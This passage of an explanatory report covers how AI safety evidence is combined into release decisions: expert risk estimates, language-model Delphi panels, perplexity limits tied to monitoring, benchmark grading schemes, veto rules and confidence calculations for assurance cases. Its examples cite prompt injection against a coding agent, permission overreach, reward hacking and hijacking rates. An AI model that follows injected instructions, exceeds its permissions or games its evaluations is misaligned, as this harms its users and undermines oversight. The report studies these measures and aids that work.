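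None of these inputs is known exactly, so Murray and colleagues ask experts for a most likely value and a range for each. A computer then draws a value from each range, calculates the damage and repeats this many times. This produces a distribution of annual damage and shows which uncertain input matters most.

The same reasoning can replace the coding agent's arbitrary 1%. Suppose the company will tolerate an expected loss of $50,000 a year from prompt injection, and a successful injection costs $5,000 on average. The threshold then depends on how many hostile instructions the agent encounters:

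| Hostile instructions per year | Highest tolerable success rate | Clean tests needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 59 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 299 |
| 5,000 | 0.2% | 1,497 |

The developer's 300 clean tests are more than enough for the first row but far too few for the last. The developer could learn more by estimating the number of attacks than by running another hundred tests.

The score threshold a developer or regulator needs depends on the burden of proof. For example, Murray and colleagues say their method could support the claim that if a model scores above some value, there is 90% confidence that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion. That would justify stopping a release under a rule that danger must be shown. A developer who has to rule danger out needs a score below which there is 90% confidence that damage will stay under $1 billion. This second score would usually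 be lower, and neither claim would cover models that scored between the two.

The weak point is the experts' judgement in the fifth step. Murray and colleagues acknowledge having very little data on harm caused by AI to check it against. They don't claim that the method suits harms that spread gradually through society, such as disruption to the labour market. The total also leaves out any scenario that nobody thought to model.

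### Can language models stand in for the experts?

Expert panels are slow. In the usual procedure, the Delphi method, experts separately give estimates and reasons, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and then revise their own. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) report in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round study takes three or four months. They replaced the experts on each panel with five copies of a language model playing different kinds of specialist, and had another copy write the summary between rounds.

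Nobody knows the true chance that a given attack will succeed, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on three cybersecurity benchmarks with published results for 10 to 23 AI agents. They hid one result at a time and asked a panel to estimate it from the others in a single round. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 as the panellists, the estimates were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Using the average of the other agents' results instead gave errors of 12.3 to 20 points. The panels' estimates had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true results.

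They then removed information to see what the panels were relying on. On two of the benchmarks, Cybench and CyberGym, hiding the names of both the agents and the benchmark turned the correlation negative. Restoring the agents' names accounted for most of the recovery, while a description of the benchmark alone made little difference. The panels were evidently using prior knowledge of particular models, which they would not have for a new model. On CyberGym, the largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. Developers are usually in that situation when they decide whether to release their most capable model yet.

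The panels' plausible ranges were also too narrow to use for setting a safety margin. They contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as calibrated confidence intervals.

Lorenz and Fritz compared the panels with human experts from three earlier studies on quantities that nobody can check. One study had asked how likely attackers would be to develop working malware with help from an AI that could solve a given hacking task, if their chance without AI was 25%. The other two covered ransomware and sea-level rise. The panels agreed with the experts on most quantities. In the ransomware study, a persistent gap came from an ambiguous question, and the answers became consistent after Lorenz and Fritz clarified it. Finding that kind of mistake in a human study would usually mean reconvening the experts.

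Agreement with experts doesn't prove that the panels are accurate, since both could be wrong for the same reasons. The disagreements were largest for long-range forecasts and open-ended counts, where the human experts were also least certain. The numbers of attackers and attempts are both open-ended counts, and in the coding agent's example the number of attempts moved the threshold from 5% to 0.2%. For now, such panels look most useful for trying out a risk model cheaply and finding which estimates human experts should review.

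### A shared bar tied to monitoring

Each developer still sets its own bars, and a cautious one may lose ground to its competitors. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed shared limits. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* for basing them partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better prediction. The logarithm of perplexity is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next.

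OpenAI published its own scores, measured on its internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. The measure is attractive mainly because developers can't write tests for abilities that nobody has anticipated.

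Under the proposal, developers would agree not to pass a first limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pachocki's example of a sufficient advance is a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, adopted the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, published eight days later. A News reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems.

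Pachocki lists serious problems with perplexity as a measure. Developers use different data, so their figures are hard to compare. Step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without changing its perplexity, so a developer could stay within the limit while its system became much more dangerous. Nobody knows the lowest achievable value, and as models approach it, smaller improvements will correspond to larger gains in ability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from private code, and that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) supports perplexity as one measure among several. It also quotes a METR employee who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure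 for pacing development but prefers it to counting computing power alone.

OpenAI has not proposed a value for the first limit or a test of whether monitoring is good enough, and the test may be harder to agree on. For the coding agent, testers could plant forbidden actions among ordinary ones and measure what share the monitor catches, with a pass threshold set beforehand. The agent's developer has never tested its monitor, so the agent would not meet such a bar even with clean results for all three risk dimensions.

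## How do many results become one status?

A roll-up rule turns several results or statuses into one. The coding agent's developer has three results to combine: 3 failures in 1,000 harmful requests, none in 300 injection attempts, and none in 100 ordinary tasks. Five possible rules give very different impressions of them:

| Roll-up rule | Outcome | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled pass rate | 99.8% | The share of all 1,400 tests that the agent passed |
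| Mean of the three pass rates | 99.9% | Average performance, counting each dimension equally |
| Pooled upper bound | About 0.55% | The highest plausible failure rate on future cases mixed in the same proportions as the tests |
| Count of evidenced dimensions | 2 of 3 | How much of the case the developer has finished |
| Weakest link | Unresolved | Whether every required claim is supported |

The weakest-link rule gives the whole case the status of its worst claim. It is the only one of the five rules that suits a deployment decision, because the claim that the agent is acceptably safe depends on all three lower claims, and the permissions claim has too few tests.

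Using the pooled upper bound instead would allow for statistical uncertainty, but it could hide a failure in one group of tests. The bound is well under the 1% threshold, but it treats the 1,400 tests as one sample, in which 71% of cases are harmful requests and only 7% are ordinary tasks. Suppose the agent had exceeded its permissions in 7 of the 100 tasks and passed everything else. The pooled upper bound would be 0.94%, still under the threshold, while the permissions result alone would have a lower bound of 3.3%, which refutes the claim.

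Pooling makes sense for estimating an overall failure rate when the tests match the mix of cases in actual use. The mean can help a developer compare two versions of an agent that had different numbers of tests, and the count helps a manager track progress.

### When every claim must hold, and when one is enough

The three risk dimensions must all hold, since an agent that resists every injection can still do harm by obeying a malicious employee. Safeguards are sometimes alternatives. A hostile instruction fails if the model ignores it, and it also fails if the permission check blocks the command that follows. The statuses combine differently in the two cases:

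| Statuses of the lower claims | Every claim must hold | One claim is enough |
|---|---|---|
| All supported | Supported | Supported |
| Some supported, the rest unresolved | Unresolved | Supported |
| Some supported, the rest refuted | Refuted | Supported |
| Some unresolved, the rest refuted | Refuted | Unresolved |
| All unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| All refuted | Refuted | Refuted |

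One good safeguard is enough because two safeguards can't both fail more often than the better one fails alone. If the permission check misses at most 1% of attacks, at most 1% can get past both the check and the model, however closely their failures are linked.

The right-hand column is less reliable when no safeguard is good enough alone. If one safeguard fails in 10% of attacks and another in 5%, neither meets a 1% threshold, so the table marks the combination as refuted. But if they fail independently, only 0.5% of attacks get past both. The developer should test such safeguards together and make a claim about the pair.

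For the coding agent, the claim that the model alone follows at most 1% of injections is refuted. The matching claim about the permission check is unresolved, because the check has been tested on only 12 forbidden commands. Combining these statuses gives "unresolved" for the claim about the whole agent, even though its 300 injection tests support that claim directly.

Alternatives also give a developer more chances to pass by luck. If it tests two inadequate safeguards at 95% confidence and relies on whichever passes, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 10%. Testing each at 97.5% confidence instead, which is the Bonferroni correction, keeps that chance to at most 5%.

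### Missing, refuted and inapplicable claims

If the coding agent's developer adds a row for insecure code but runs no tests for it, the pooled pass rate and pooled bound stay the same, because the new row adds no results to the calculation. The mean stays at 99.9% if the developer ignores the blank row and falls to 74.9% if it counts the blank as zero. Neither figure measures how securely the agent writes code. The count becomes 2 of 4, and the weakest-link status is still unresolved, with the untested row as a second reason.

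Each rule therefore needs its own instructions for claims without an ordinary passing result:

| Roll-up rule | No evidence | Refuted | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled rate or bound | Name the gap beside the figure | Report the failure separately | Leave out |
| Mean of pass rates | Withhold the mean, or say what it omits | Report the failure separately | Leave out and state how many dimensions remain |
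| Count | Keep in the total as not evidenced | Keep in the total and name the claim | Remove from the total |
| Every claim must hold | Unresolved | Refuted | Leave out |
| One claim is enough | Unresolved, unless another claim is supported | Rely on another claim | Leave out |

"Not applicable" deserves the most suspicion, because a developer can use it to improve any of these summaries without running a test. Software can also wrongly mark a dimension as evidenced when none of its claims apply, if it checks only that no claim is refuted or unresolved. The software should mark that dimension "not applicable".

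### Compensation and weights

Averages allow compensation, in which a high score on one dimension offsets a low score on another. Suppose system A scores 99, 99 and 80 on three dimensions, and system B scores 93 on each.

| Weights | System A | System B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92.7 | 93 | B |
| 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 95.2 | 93 | A |

Only the weights changed, not the systems. A has the higher composite score whenever the weight on its weak dimension is below 6/19, or about 32%. Someone choosing between the systems therefore has to decide how much that weakness matters, and the composite score alone doesn't show that decision.

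Sometimes no set of weights is appropriate. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems with physical bodies, argues that capability and safety cannot substitute for each other. A high average success rate can hide rare but severe failures, while a robot that refuses every task is useless. A developer could set a minimum score for each dimension and calculate averages only for systems that meet every minimum. If the minimum were 90, A would fail under any weights.

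### How AILuminate grades a chatbot

AILuminate is a family of benchmarks from MLCommons, an independent organisation that develops tests for AI systems. Its safety benchmark covers 12 kinds of hazardous content, including weapons, self-harm, hate and privacy violations. MLCommons still lists version 1.0 of this benchmark, alongside a draft benchmark for jailbreaks. *AILuminate* (2025), the paper that introduced version 1.0, describes the grading:

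1. Testers send the system 12,000 confidential prompts, 1,000 for each hazard. The prompts imitate malicious or vulnerable users with little or moderate knowledge of AI safety, but not expert attackers.
2. A group of language models classifies each response as violating or not violating the benchmark's written standard.
3. The score is the percentage of responses that violate the standard.
4. Software divides this score by the score of a reference system. The reference comes from the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse score of the two.
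5. The resulting ratio determines the grade, except that the top grade requires an absolute score.

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of responses violate the standard |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

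MLCommons repeats the calculation for each hazard, so every system gets 12 hazard grades as well as an overall one. Because every hazard has the same number of prompts, the pooled score equals the plain average of the 12 hazard scores. No hazard can dominate by having more prompts, as one dimension did for the coding agent, but good results on some hazards can still offset a bad result on another. Suppose the reference rate is 2% for every hazard, and a system violates the standard on 10% of weapons prompts and nowhere else. Its overall violation rate is 0.83%, so its overall grade is Very Good even though its weapons grade is Poor.

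Anyone who looked at the hazard grades would see this. But MLCommons' publicity rules allow a vendor to state the overall grade alone if it names the system, language, benchmark and version, and gives the date it retrieved the result.

The grades use observed violation rates and don't adjust for the number of prompts. A system can earn Excellent with 12 violations in 12,000 responses, although the upper confidence bound on its violation rate would be 0.16%. Under the coding agent developer's rule, it could have at most six violations.

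Classification errors are probably a bigger source of uncertainty. MLCommons tuned its classifiers to miss as few violations as possible, so they wrongly flag many acceptable responses. The same bias affects the reference system's results, which reduces the effect on grades, but *AILuminate* warns that a result's margin of error can span more than one grade.

A relative grade can also change when the system doesn't. A system with a 2.5% violation rate gets Good if the reference rate is 2%. If better open models lower the reference rate to 1.25%, the same system gets Fair. MLCommons expects the reference to improve over time and intends this to raise the standard. A buyer comparing grades from different years would need to know the reference rate used for each grade.

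The scheme classes sexual content and specialised advice as "contextual" hazards. Users of the standard may exclude these where they do no harm, for example sexual content in an application for adults. Two overall scores are therefore comparable only if both exclude the same hazards.

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists, without a grade, systems whose providers prohibited testing or asked MLCommons to omit their results. These include models from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA. Listing them is better than leaving them out, because readers can tell a system whose provider refused from one that nobody considered.

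MLCommons wants one overall grade so that people without technical training can decide whether to release, buy or permit a system. This is hard to reconcile with its warning that the tests have only "negative predictive power", meaning that a bad result reveals a problem but a good one doesn't establish safety. A bad grade could reasonably justify rejecting a chatbot, but someone who wants to approve one needs other evidence.

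### How the AI Safety Index grades a company

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of systems. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The grading works as follows:

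1. The institute's staff collect evidence on each indicator from public documents, press reports, benchmarks and a survey of the companies.
2. A panel of seven independent experts reads the evidence. Each expert gives every company a letter grade in the domains that match the expert's knowledge, and decides how much each indicator matters.
3. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages the experts' grades in each domain.
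4. It averages the six domain scores, with equal weight, and converts the result back to a letter.

Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. Its B+ in information sharing and B in governance offset its D+ in existential safety. If existential safety counted for half the total and the other domains shared the rest equally, Anthropic's score would be about 2.2, a C. It would probably still come first, since it leads every domain except risk assessment, where OpenAI scores slightly higher.

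Converting scores to letter grades can distort small differences. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), OpenAI scored 2.31, just over the boundary for a C+. In the next edition it scored 2.28, a C. Google DeepMind's score fell further, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade stayed at C. The institute also added two indicators and a new expert between the editions, so a fall of 0.03 need not mean that OpenAI's practices got worse.

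Letter grades can hide differences too. Z.ai ranked above Alibaba Cloud by 0.01, although Alibaba's published grade was equal or better in all six domains. This is possible because the institute averages the underlying numerical scores. It keeps the individual experts' grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or a split between an A and an F.

Missing evidence is a bigger problem for this index than for AILuminate, because companies control much of what the experts see. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that four of the nine companies (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) didn't complete the survey. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it struggles to distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice. Taking part in the survey is an indicator, so not responding can lower a company's grade. This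 gives companies a reason to disclose more, but the grade may understate how careful a secretive company is.

### What composite scores are good for

A single score lets people compare many systems or companies at once. A buyer considering ten chatbots is unlikely to read ten assurance cases. In AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), Peter Mattson of MLCommons defends AILuminate's grades as something a non-expert can understand and use.

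Composite scores can also show progress that a weakest-link rule would miss. Under that rule, six of the nine companies in the Summer 2026 index would get an F because they failed existential safety. Meta, whose average earned a D+, would get the same grade as Mistral, which came last. Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth since the previous edition, but its weakest-link grade would have been F both times.

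Public pressure is another reason to publish rankings. Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), an AFP news report, highlighted Anthropic's first place and the industry's failure to deal with existential threats. But this coverage doesn't show that companies changed anything in response. The institute notes that several developers published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the US and EU, which may explain some of the improvement.

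A ranking also encourages developers to improve whatever raises the score. MLCommons keeps its official prompts and the details of its classifiers secret partly because a developer that had them could tune a system to get a perfect grade without making it much safer.

When users care about different risks, the results can instead be published separately. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker by the safety company Gray Swan that covers 17 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking (exploiting loopholes to score well without doing the task), at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the hardest to hijack with hidden instructions, which succeeded 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. A company whose agent reads emails from strangers would probably care more about hijacking than reward hacking, but whoever designs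 a composite score would have to choose the weights for it.

### Rules that can veto a release

In Srivastava's R-BED procedure, the person responsible chooses one of five decisions: Deploy, Restrict (operate within stated limits), Escalate (refer the decision to a higher authority), Remediate (fix the problem and retest) or Stop. Eight rules limit when that person may choose Deploy or Restrict. The procedure never combines its dimensions into a score.

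| Rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1. Authorisation | A named person has authorised the system, with a date and an expiry |
| 2. Invalidation | The record states what would end the authorisation and how monitoring would detect it |
| 3. Refuted claims | No Deploy with a refuted material claim, or with an absolute prohibition that is refuted or unresolved. Thresholds must come before tests |
| 4. Unresolved claims | No Deploy while a claim tied to a high-consequence harm is unresolved |
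| 5. Limits on Restrict | Restrict needs a stated scope, exposure limit, duration and population. If a refuted or unresolved claim is tied to a high-consequence harm, a proven control outside the model must also prevent that harm |
| 6. Controls | The case may rely on a control only with evidence that it works |
| 7. Independence | For high-consequence harms, some evidence must come from outside the team that builds or operates the system, the approver must be neither the evaluator nor the business owner, and the record must cite specialist assessments of any security and privacy objectives in scope |
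| 8. Remaining risk | The record gives an upper bound or admits that the risk is unknown. It never treats the risk as zero |

A harm is high-consequence if it is severe, irreversible or rated high in severity. Srivastava makes this judgement before taking any safeguard into account, so a developer can't avoid the stricter rules by citing its permission check.

Rules 3 and 4 are vetoes on Deploy, so no other result can outweigh them. They are less strict than the weakest-link rule in that an unresolved claim doesn't always block deployment. Suppose the worst thing the coding agent could do by exceeding its permissions is make an edit that a programmer can easily undo. The permissions claim would still be unresolved, but rule 4 wouldn't apply, and the company could deploy the agent if it met the other rules.

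Now suppose the agent could permanently delete customer data. Rule 4 would block Deploy, and Rule 5 would block Restrict because the permission check has passed only a design review and nobody has shown how well it works. A pilot with 5% of the company's programmers wouldn't satisfy Rule 5, since it would reduce deletions without preventing them. The developer would have to choose Remediate and test the check.

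The company can make an exception, but it must record the reason, the approver and an expiry date, and the claim remains unresolved. Under a composite score, a manager could get the same release approved by lowering the weight on permissions, and a later reader might never notice.

A developer can avoid a veto by leaving an awkward claim off the list or calling it immaterial. Srivastava also warns that a record can satisfy all eight rules and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor. The hypotheses he has not yet tested include whether the rules block the right releases.

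Vetoes can also block good systems by chance, and the risk grows with the number of claims. Suppose an agent's true failure rate is 0.5% on all three dimensions, half the threshold. If the developer runs 299 tests per dimension and allows no failures, there is only about a 1% chance that the results will support all three claims. With 3,000 tests per dimension, the developer can allow up to 20 failures in each, and the chance rises to about 77%. A developer who wants to use vetoes should plan for that many tests from the start, or it will be tempted to drop claims that are unresolved.

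## Can confidence in a whole case be calculated?

Several methods produce a confidence figure for a whole assurance case, but there is little evidence that any of them is accurate enough to base a release decision on. Confidence in a case is the degree of belief that the top claim is true, given the whole argument. A weakest-link status doesn't measure this. If the coding agent's developer finished its permission tests and all three claims were supported, the case would get the status "supported". A case with 300 supported claims would get the same status, even though its argument has many more places where it could be wrong.

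### Probabilities inside and outside a claim

"At most 1% of hostile instructions succeed" is a claim about how often the agent fails. The argument for this claim might leave a reviewer 90% confident that it is true. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) calls the 1% an internal probability and the 90% an external one.

A developer can often raise the 90% by weakening the claim. The same tests would justify more confidence that at most 5% of instructions succeed, and much less confidence that none ever do. A confidence figure therefore means little without the exact wording of the claim. Diemert and Weber (2025) also warn in *Certus* that non-experts may take 93% confidence in a case to mean a 7% chance that the system will fail.

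### Multiplying confidence and adding doubts

Assurance 2.0 has offered two simple ways to calculate external confidence. Both start from the reviewer's confidence in each lower claim and in the side-claim, the condition that makes the step from the lower claims to the top claim valid. For the coding agent, the side-claim is that the three risk dimensions cover the ways it could do serious harm. The top claim follows only if the side-claim and all three lower claims are true.

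The product method multiplies the four confidences:

confidence in the top claim = P(side-claim) × P(claim 1) × P(claim 2) × P(claim 3)

The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubts, where doubt is 1 minus confidence:

confidence in the top claim ≥ 1 − (sum of the four doubts)

Suppose the permission tests are finished, and the reviewer is 95% confident in each of the three claims and 90% confident in the side-claim. Multiplying these gives 0.95³ × 0.90, or 77%. Adding the doubts instead gives 25%, so confidence in the whole case is at least 75%.

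The product is correct only if the four statements are independent. Whether or not they are, the sum of doubts gives the lowest confidence consistent with the reviewer's four figures, which is the right answer if no two of the statements could be false together. The highest is 90%, which is right if the three claims could be false only when the side-claim was false too.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied both methods to a small part of the cyber safety case template by Goemans and colleagues. The claim was that the developer could detect a new kind of attack and take the AI offline within seven days. Three lower claims supported it: monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five days of detection, and they take the system offline within one day of the case's top claim becoming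 false. A side-claim stated that these steps follow one another without delay. Each lower claim also had its own side-claim, for example that a test of the shutdown procedure resembled a real emergency, which made seven judgements in all.

Multiplying seven made-up confidences of between 60% and 90% gave an overall confidence of about 17%. The sum-of-doubts method gave an overall confidence of zero, because the doubts added up to 150%. To reach 95% overall, each of the seven judgements would need about 99.3% confidence.

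The requirement gets stricter as the case grows. The last row of this table uses the average number of pieces of evidence in six published assurance cases that Diemert and Weber (2026) list in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*.

| Judgements that must all be right | Confidence needed in each for 95% overall | Overall confidence if each is 99.3% (product) |
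|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.3% | 95% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 70% |
| 110 | 99.95% | 46% |

The middle column comes from the sum of doubts, so it holds whether or not the judgements are independent, while the last column assumes independence. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but Bloomfield and Rushby state that the sum of doubts also applies to correlated claims.

Hardly anyone could justify 99.9% confidence that staff would shut down a profitable system on time, or explain why the figure shouldn't be 99%. Barrett and colleagues suggest asking a panel of language models to estimate such probabilities. This would make the judgements easier to repeat, but they could still be wrong.

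Both methods also tend to penalise thorough cases. Suppose the reviewer splits the injection claim into two, one for instructions hidden in code comments and one for those hidden in web pages. If both get the original 95%, the overall figure falls, although the agent hasn't changed. A consistent reviewer would raise each to around 97.5%, but few people can judge probabilities that finely.

Bloomfield and Rushby, who proposed the two methods, no longer recommend either for general use. They found that the results are always very low near the top of the tree and barely depend on the argument's structure. Barrett and colleagues agree with Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier advice to use such figures for comparisons, not as absolute values. For the coding agent, raising confidence in one of the three claims from 95% to 99% increases the product from 77% to 80%, while raising confidence in the side-claim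 from 90% to 99% increases it to 85%. The developer would therefore probably gain more from looking for missing risk dimensions than from running more injection tests.

### What a second line of argument adds

Multiplying confidences and adding doubts both treat every lower claim as necessary. But sometimes two arguments support the same claim separately, and the second should increase confidence. For example, a code review and a set of tests might each support the claim that the permission check works.

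Suppose each line of argument has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. If nobody knows how the errors are related, the Fréchet bounds give the possible range, where a and b are the two chances of error:

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both wrong) ≤ min(a, b)

Here the range is 0 to 10%. At 10%, the second line adds nothing because it is wrong whenever the first one is.

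A shared assumption can make it much more likely that both lines of evidence are wrong. Suppose there is a 5% chance that some commands bypass the permission check and that neither the code reviewers nor the testers would notice. Both lines would then be wrong. If their remaining errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is about 5.3%, compared with 1% if all their errors were independent. Adding a third line of evidence that would also miss the bypass reduces this only to 5.0%. The developer would gain more by comparing the server's own record of executed commands with the commands that the check processed.

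The newer method from Bloomfield and Rushby considers why an argument has several lower claims. Claims that deal with different circumstances are all necessary. Claims that deal with the same circumstances in different ways can make the parent claim more certain than any one of them could alone. For example, testing and automatic code analysis each remove some of the concerns about a program, and the remaining doubt comes from concerns that neither removes. The calculation uses only elementary probability, but the reviewer must judge how much the two sets of concerns overlap.

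### Four methods on one small claim

Other methods allow more flexible rules for passing confidence up the tree. Suppose that either a sound code review or a sound set of tests would be enough to establish that the permission check lets through at most 1% of forbidden commands, and that the reviewer is 75% confident in the code review and 50% confident in the tests. Four of these methods give noticeably different answers for confidence in the claim. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) uses the same two figures to illustrate alternative arguments.

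A Bayesian network gives each claim a probability of being true. A table gives the parent claim's probability for each combination of true and false lower claims. A full table for ten lower claims would have 1,024 rows, so Hobbs and Lloyd use a shortcut, which Diemert and Weber describe. The user chooses a "noisy OR" if one lower claim is enough or a "noisy AND" if all are necessary, and then sets a weight for each lower claim. If the review is 75% likely to be sound and the tests 50%, the noisy OR with full weights gives 1 − 0.25 × 0.50, or 87.5%. The noisy AND gives 37.5%, so the choice between them matters more than a small error in the inputs. If the reviewer thinks a sound review would establish the claim only 90% of the time and sound tests only 80%, the noisy OR falls to 80.5%. The network can also include a shared assumption as a separate node, so that the result reflects the dependence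 between the two lines of evidence.

Dempster–Shafer theory separates doubt from disbelief. The reviewer can assign 75% belief to the claim based on the code review and leave 25% uncommitted, which counts neither for nor against the claim. The tests give 50% belief and leave 50% uncommitted. The combined belief is 87.5%, as in the Bayesian network, but the remaining 12.5% means "don't know" instead of "false".

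The difference matters when evidence conflicts. If the tests had instead given 50% belief that the claim was false, Dempster's rule for combining evidence would give 60% belief that it is true, 20% that it is false and 20% uncommitted. The rule discards the combinations in which pieces of evidence contradict each other and rescales the rest. Guiochet and colleagues use a simpler version that sets disbelief to zero, so a bad test result could reduce belief that a claim is true but could not add belief that it is false.

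Subjective logic also uses belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 100%. It includes a base rate, the probability that the claim is true before anyone has evidence about it. When two independent sources support the same claim, an operation called cumulative fusion adds their evidence together. Here it gives 80% belief and 20% uncertainty. With a base rate of 50%, half of the uncertainty counts towards the claim, so the probability that the claim is true is 90%.

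*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, May 2026) sets out rules for applying subjective logic to a whole argument in Goal Structuring Notation. For each arrow, the reviewer must also judge how likely the conclusion is if the support is sound, and how likely it is if the support is not. If those are 90% and 20%, the 90% from the code review and tests becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 83%, for the conclusion. The reviewer can keep an assumption, such as that every command passes through the check, as a condition on the claims above it, or factor it into the figure at one point. In the second case, the method marks the assumption as used so that nobody discounts for it twice.

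Herd and colleagues also give a formula for turning counts into belief. With r pieces of evidence for a claim, s against it and a constant that is usually 2:

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

A developer could easily misuse this formula. Counting each of the permission check's 12 refusals as one piece of positive evidence gives 86% belief. That might be reasonable for the claim that the check will refuse the next forbidden command, but it is far too high for the claim that the check lets through at most 1% of forbidden commands, because the upper confidence bound on that rate after 12 clean tests is 22%.

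Certus, a language Diemert and Weber designed, lets the reviewer express confidence in words instead of numbers. Each word stands for a fuzzy set, a set that a value can partly belong to. "High" confidence fully includes values from 0.6 to 0.8 and partly includes values down to 0.5 and up to 0.9. The reviewer might enter "high" for the code review and "medium" for the tests, and then write a rule for combining them.

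Certus has a built-in rule called FUSE, which scores seven levels from 0 for "zero" to 6 for "certain", averages the scores and rounds down. "High" scores 4 and "medium" scores 3, so the result is "medium". Adding the tests therefore lowers the reviewer's confidence under FUSE but raises it under the other three methods. FUSE is a poor choice for alternative lines of argument, but the reviewer can see this in the rule and replace the rule with another, such as "if the review is high and the tests are at least medium, the claim is very high".

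| Method | Confidence in the review and tests | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network, noisy OR | 75% and 50% | 87.5% true, 12.5% false |
| Dempster–Shafer theory | 75% and 50% belief, the rest uncommitted | 87.5% belief, 12.5% uncommitted |
| Subjective logic, cumulative fusion | 75% and 50% belief, the rest uncertain | 80% belief, 20% uncertainty |
| Certus, FUSE | High and medium | Medium |

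A developer who set a threshold of 85% after seeing these results could make the claim pass or fail by choosing the method. The method and its settings therefore need to be fixed before the assessment, as a test threshold does.

The methods also take time. In June 2026, Diemert and Weber estimated the work for a case with about 350 nodes:

| Method | Estimated time | Decisions with sensible defaults | Decisions in the worst case |
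|---|---|---|---|
| Certus | 13 hours | 390 | 10,141 |
| Bayesian network | 14 hours | 480 | 971 |
| Dempster–Shafer theory | 26 hours | 735 | 1,716 |

These figures come from a model rather than from timing real users. Diemert and Weber, who designed Certus, assumed that each judgement about evidence takes five minutes, that each decision about a step in the argument takes 30 seconds, and that defaults suffice for four steps in five. The Dempster–Shafer method has the highest estimate mainly because it needs two judgements for each piece of evidence, one about whether to accept it and one about how sure the reviewer is. If the second judgement took one minute instead of five, the estimate would fall from 26 hours to about 17. Either amount of time is small for a frontier AI release, if the result is useful.

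### Do the numbers deserve trust?

The NASA study *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined 12 techniques and found almost no evidence that they work. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or a close relative, and one used a weighted average. Only two of the proposals included any empirical assessment. The usual support was a single worked example that gave a plausible answer.

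For each of the 12 techniques, Graydon and Holloway reproduced the published example where they could, then looked for a similar argument in which the technique gave an implausible answer. They found one for nine techniques. The three exceptions included Hobbs and Lloyd's Bayesian network.

A weighted average of confidence has the same weakness as a composite score, because high confidence about most hazards can hide a hazard that nobody has controlled.

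Graydon and Holloway accept that a counterexample doesn't prove a technique is worse on average than unaided judgement, but they place the burden of proof on its proponents. They want controlled experiments or historical studies, and conclude that the techniques "require further validation" before anyone recommends them for deciding whether to field a critical system. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their newer method escapes the known counterexamples. That is a reason to prefer it to the older techniques, but it isn't the validation Graydon and Holloway asked for.

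Practitioners are sceptical too. Barrett and colleagues report a 2024 study that interviewed 19 of them about how they gain confidence in safety cases. Thirteen had a negative view of quantitative methods, one had a positive view, and five had no opinion or were unclear. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative evidence to a single number. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful estimates for them. Nineteen interviews can't establish whether the methods work, and the answers may partly reflect unfamiliarity, since at most two of the practitioners named Assurance 2.0, Bayesian networks or Dempster–Shafer theory as a way they gained confidence.

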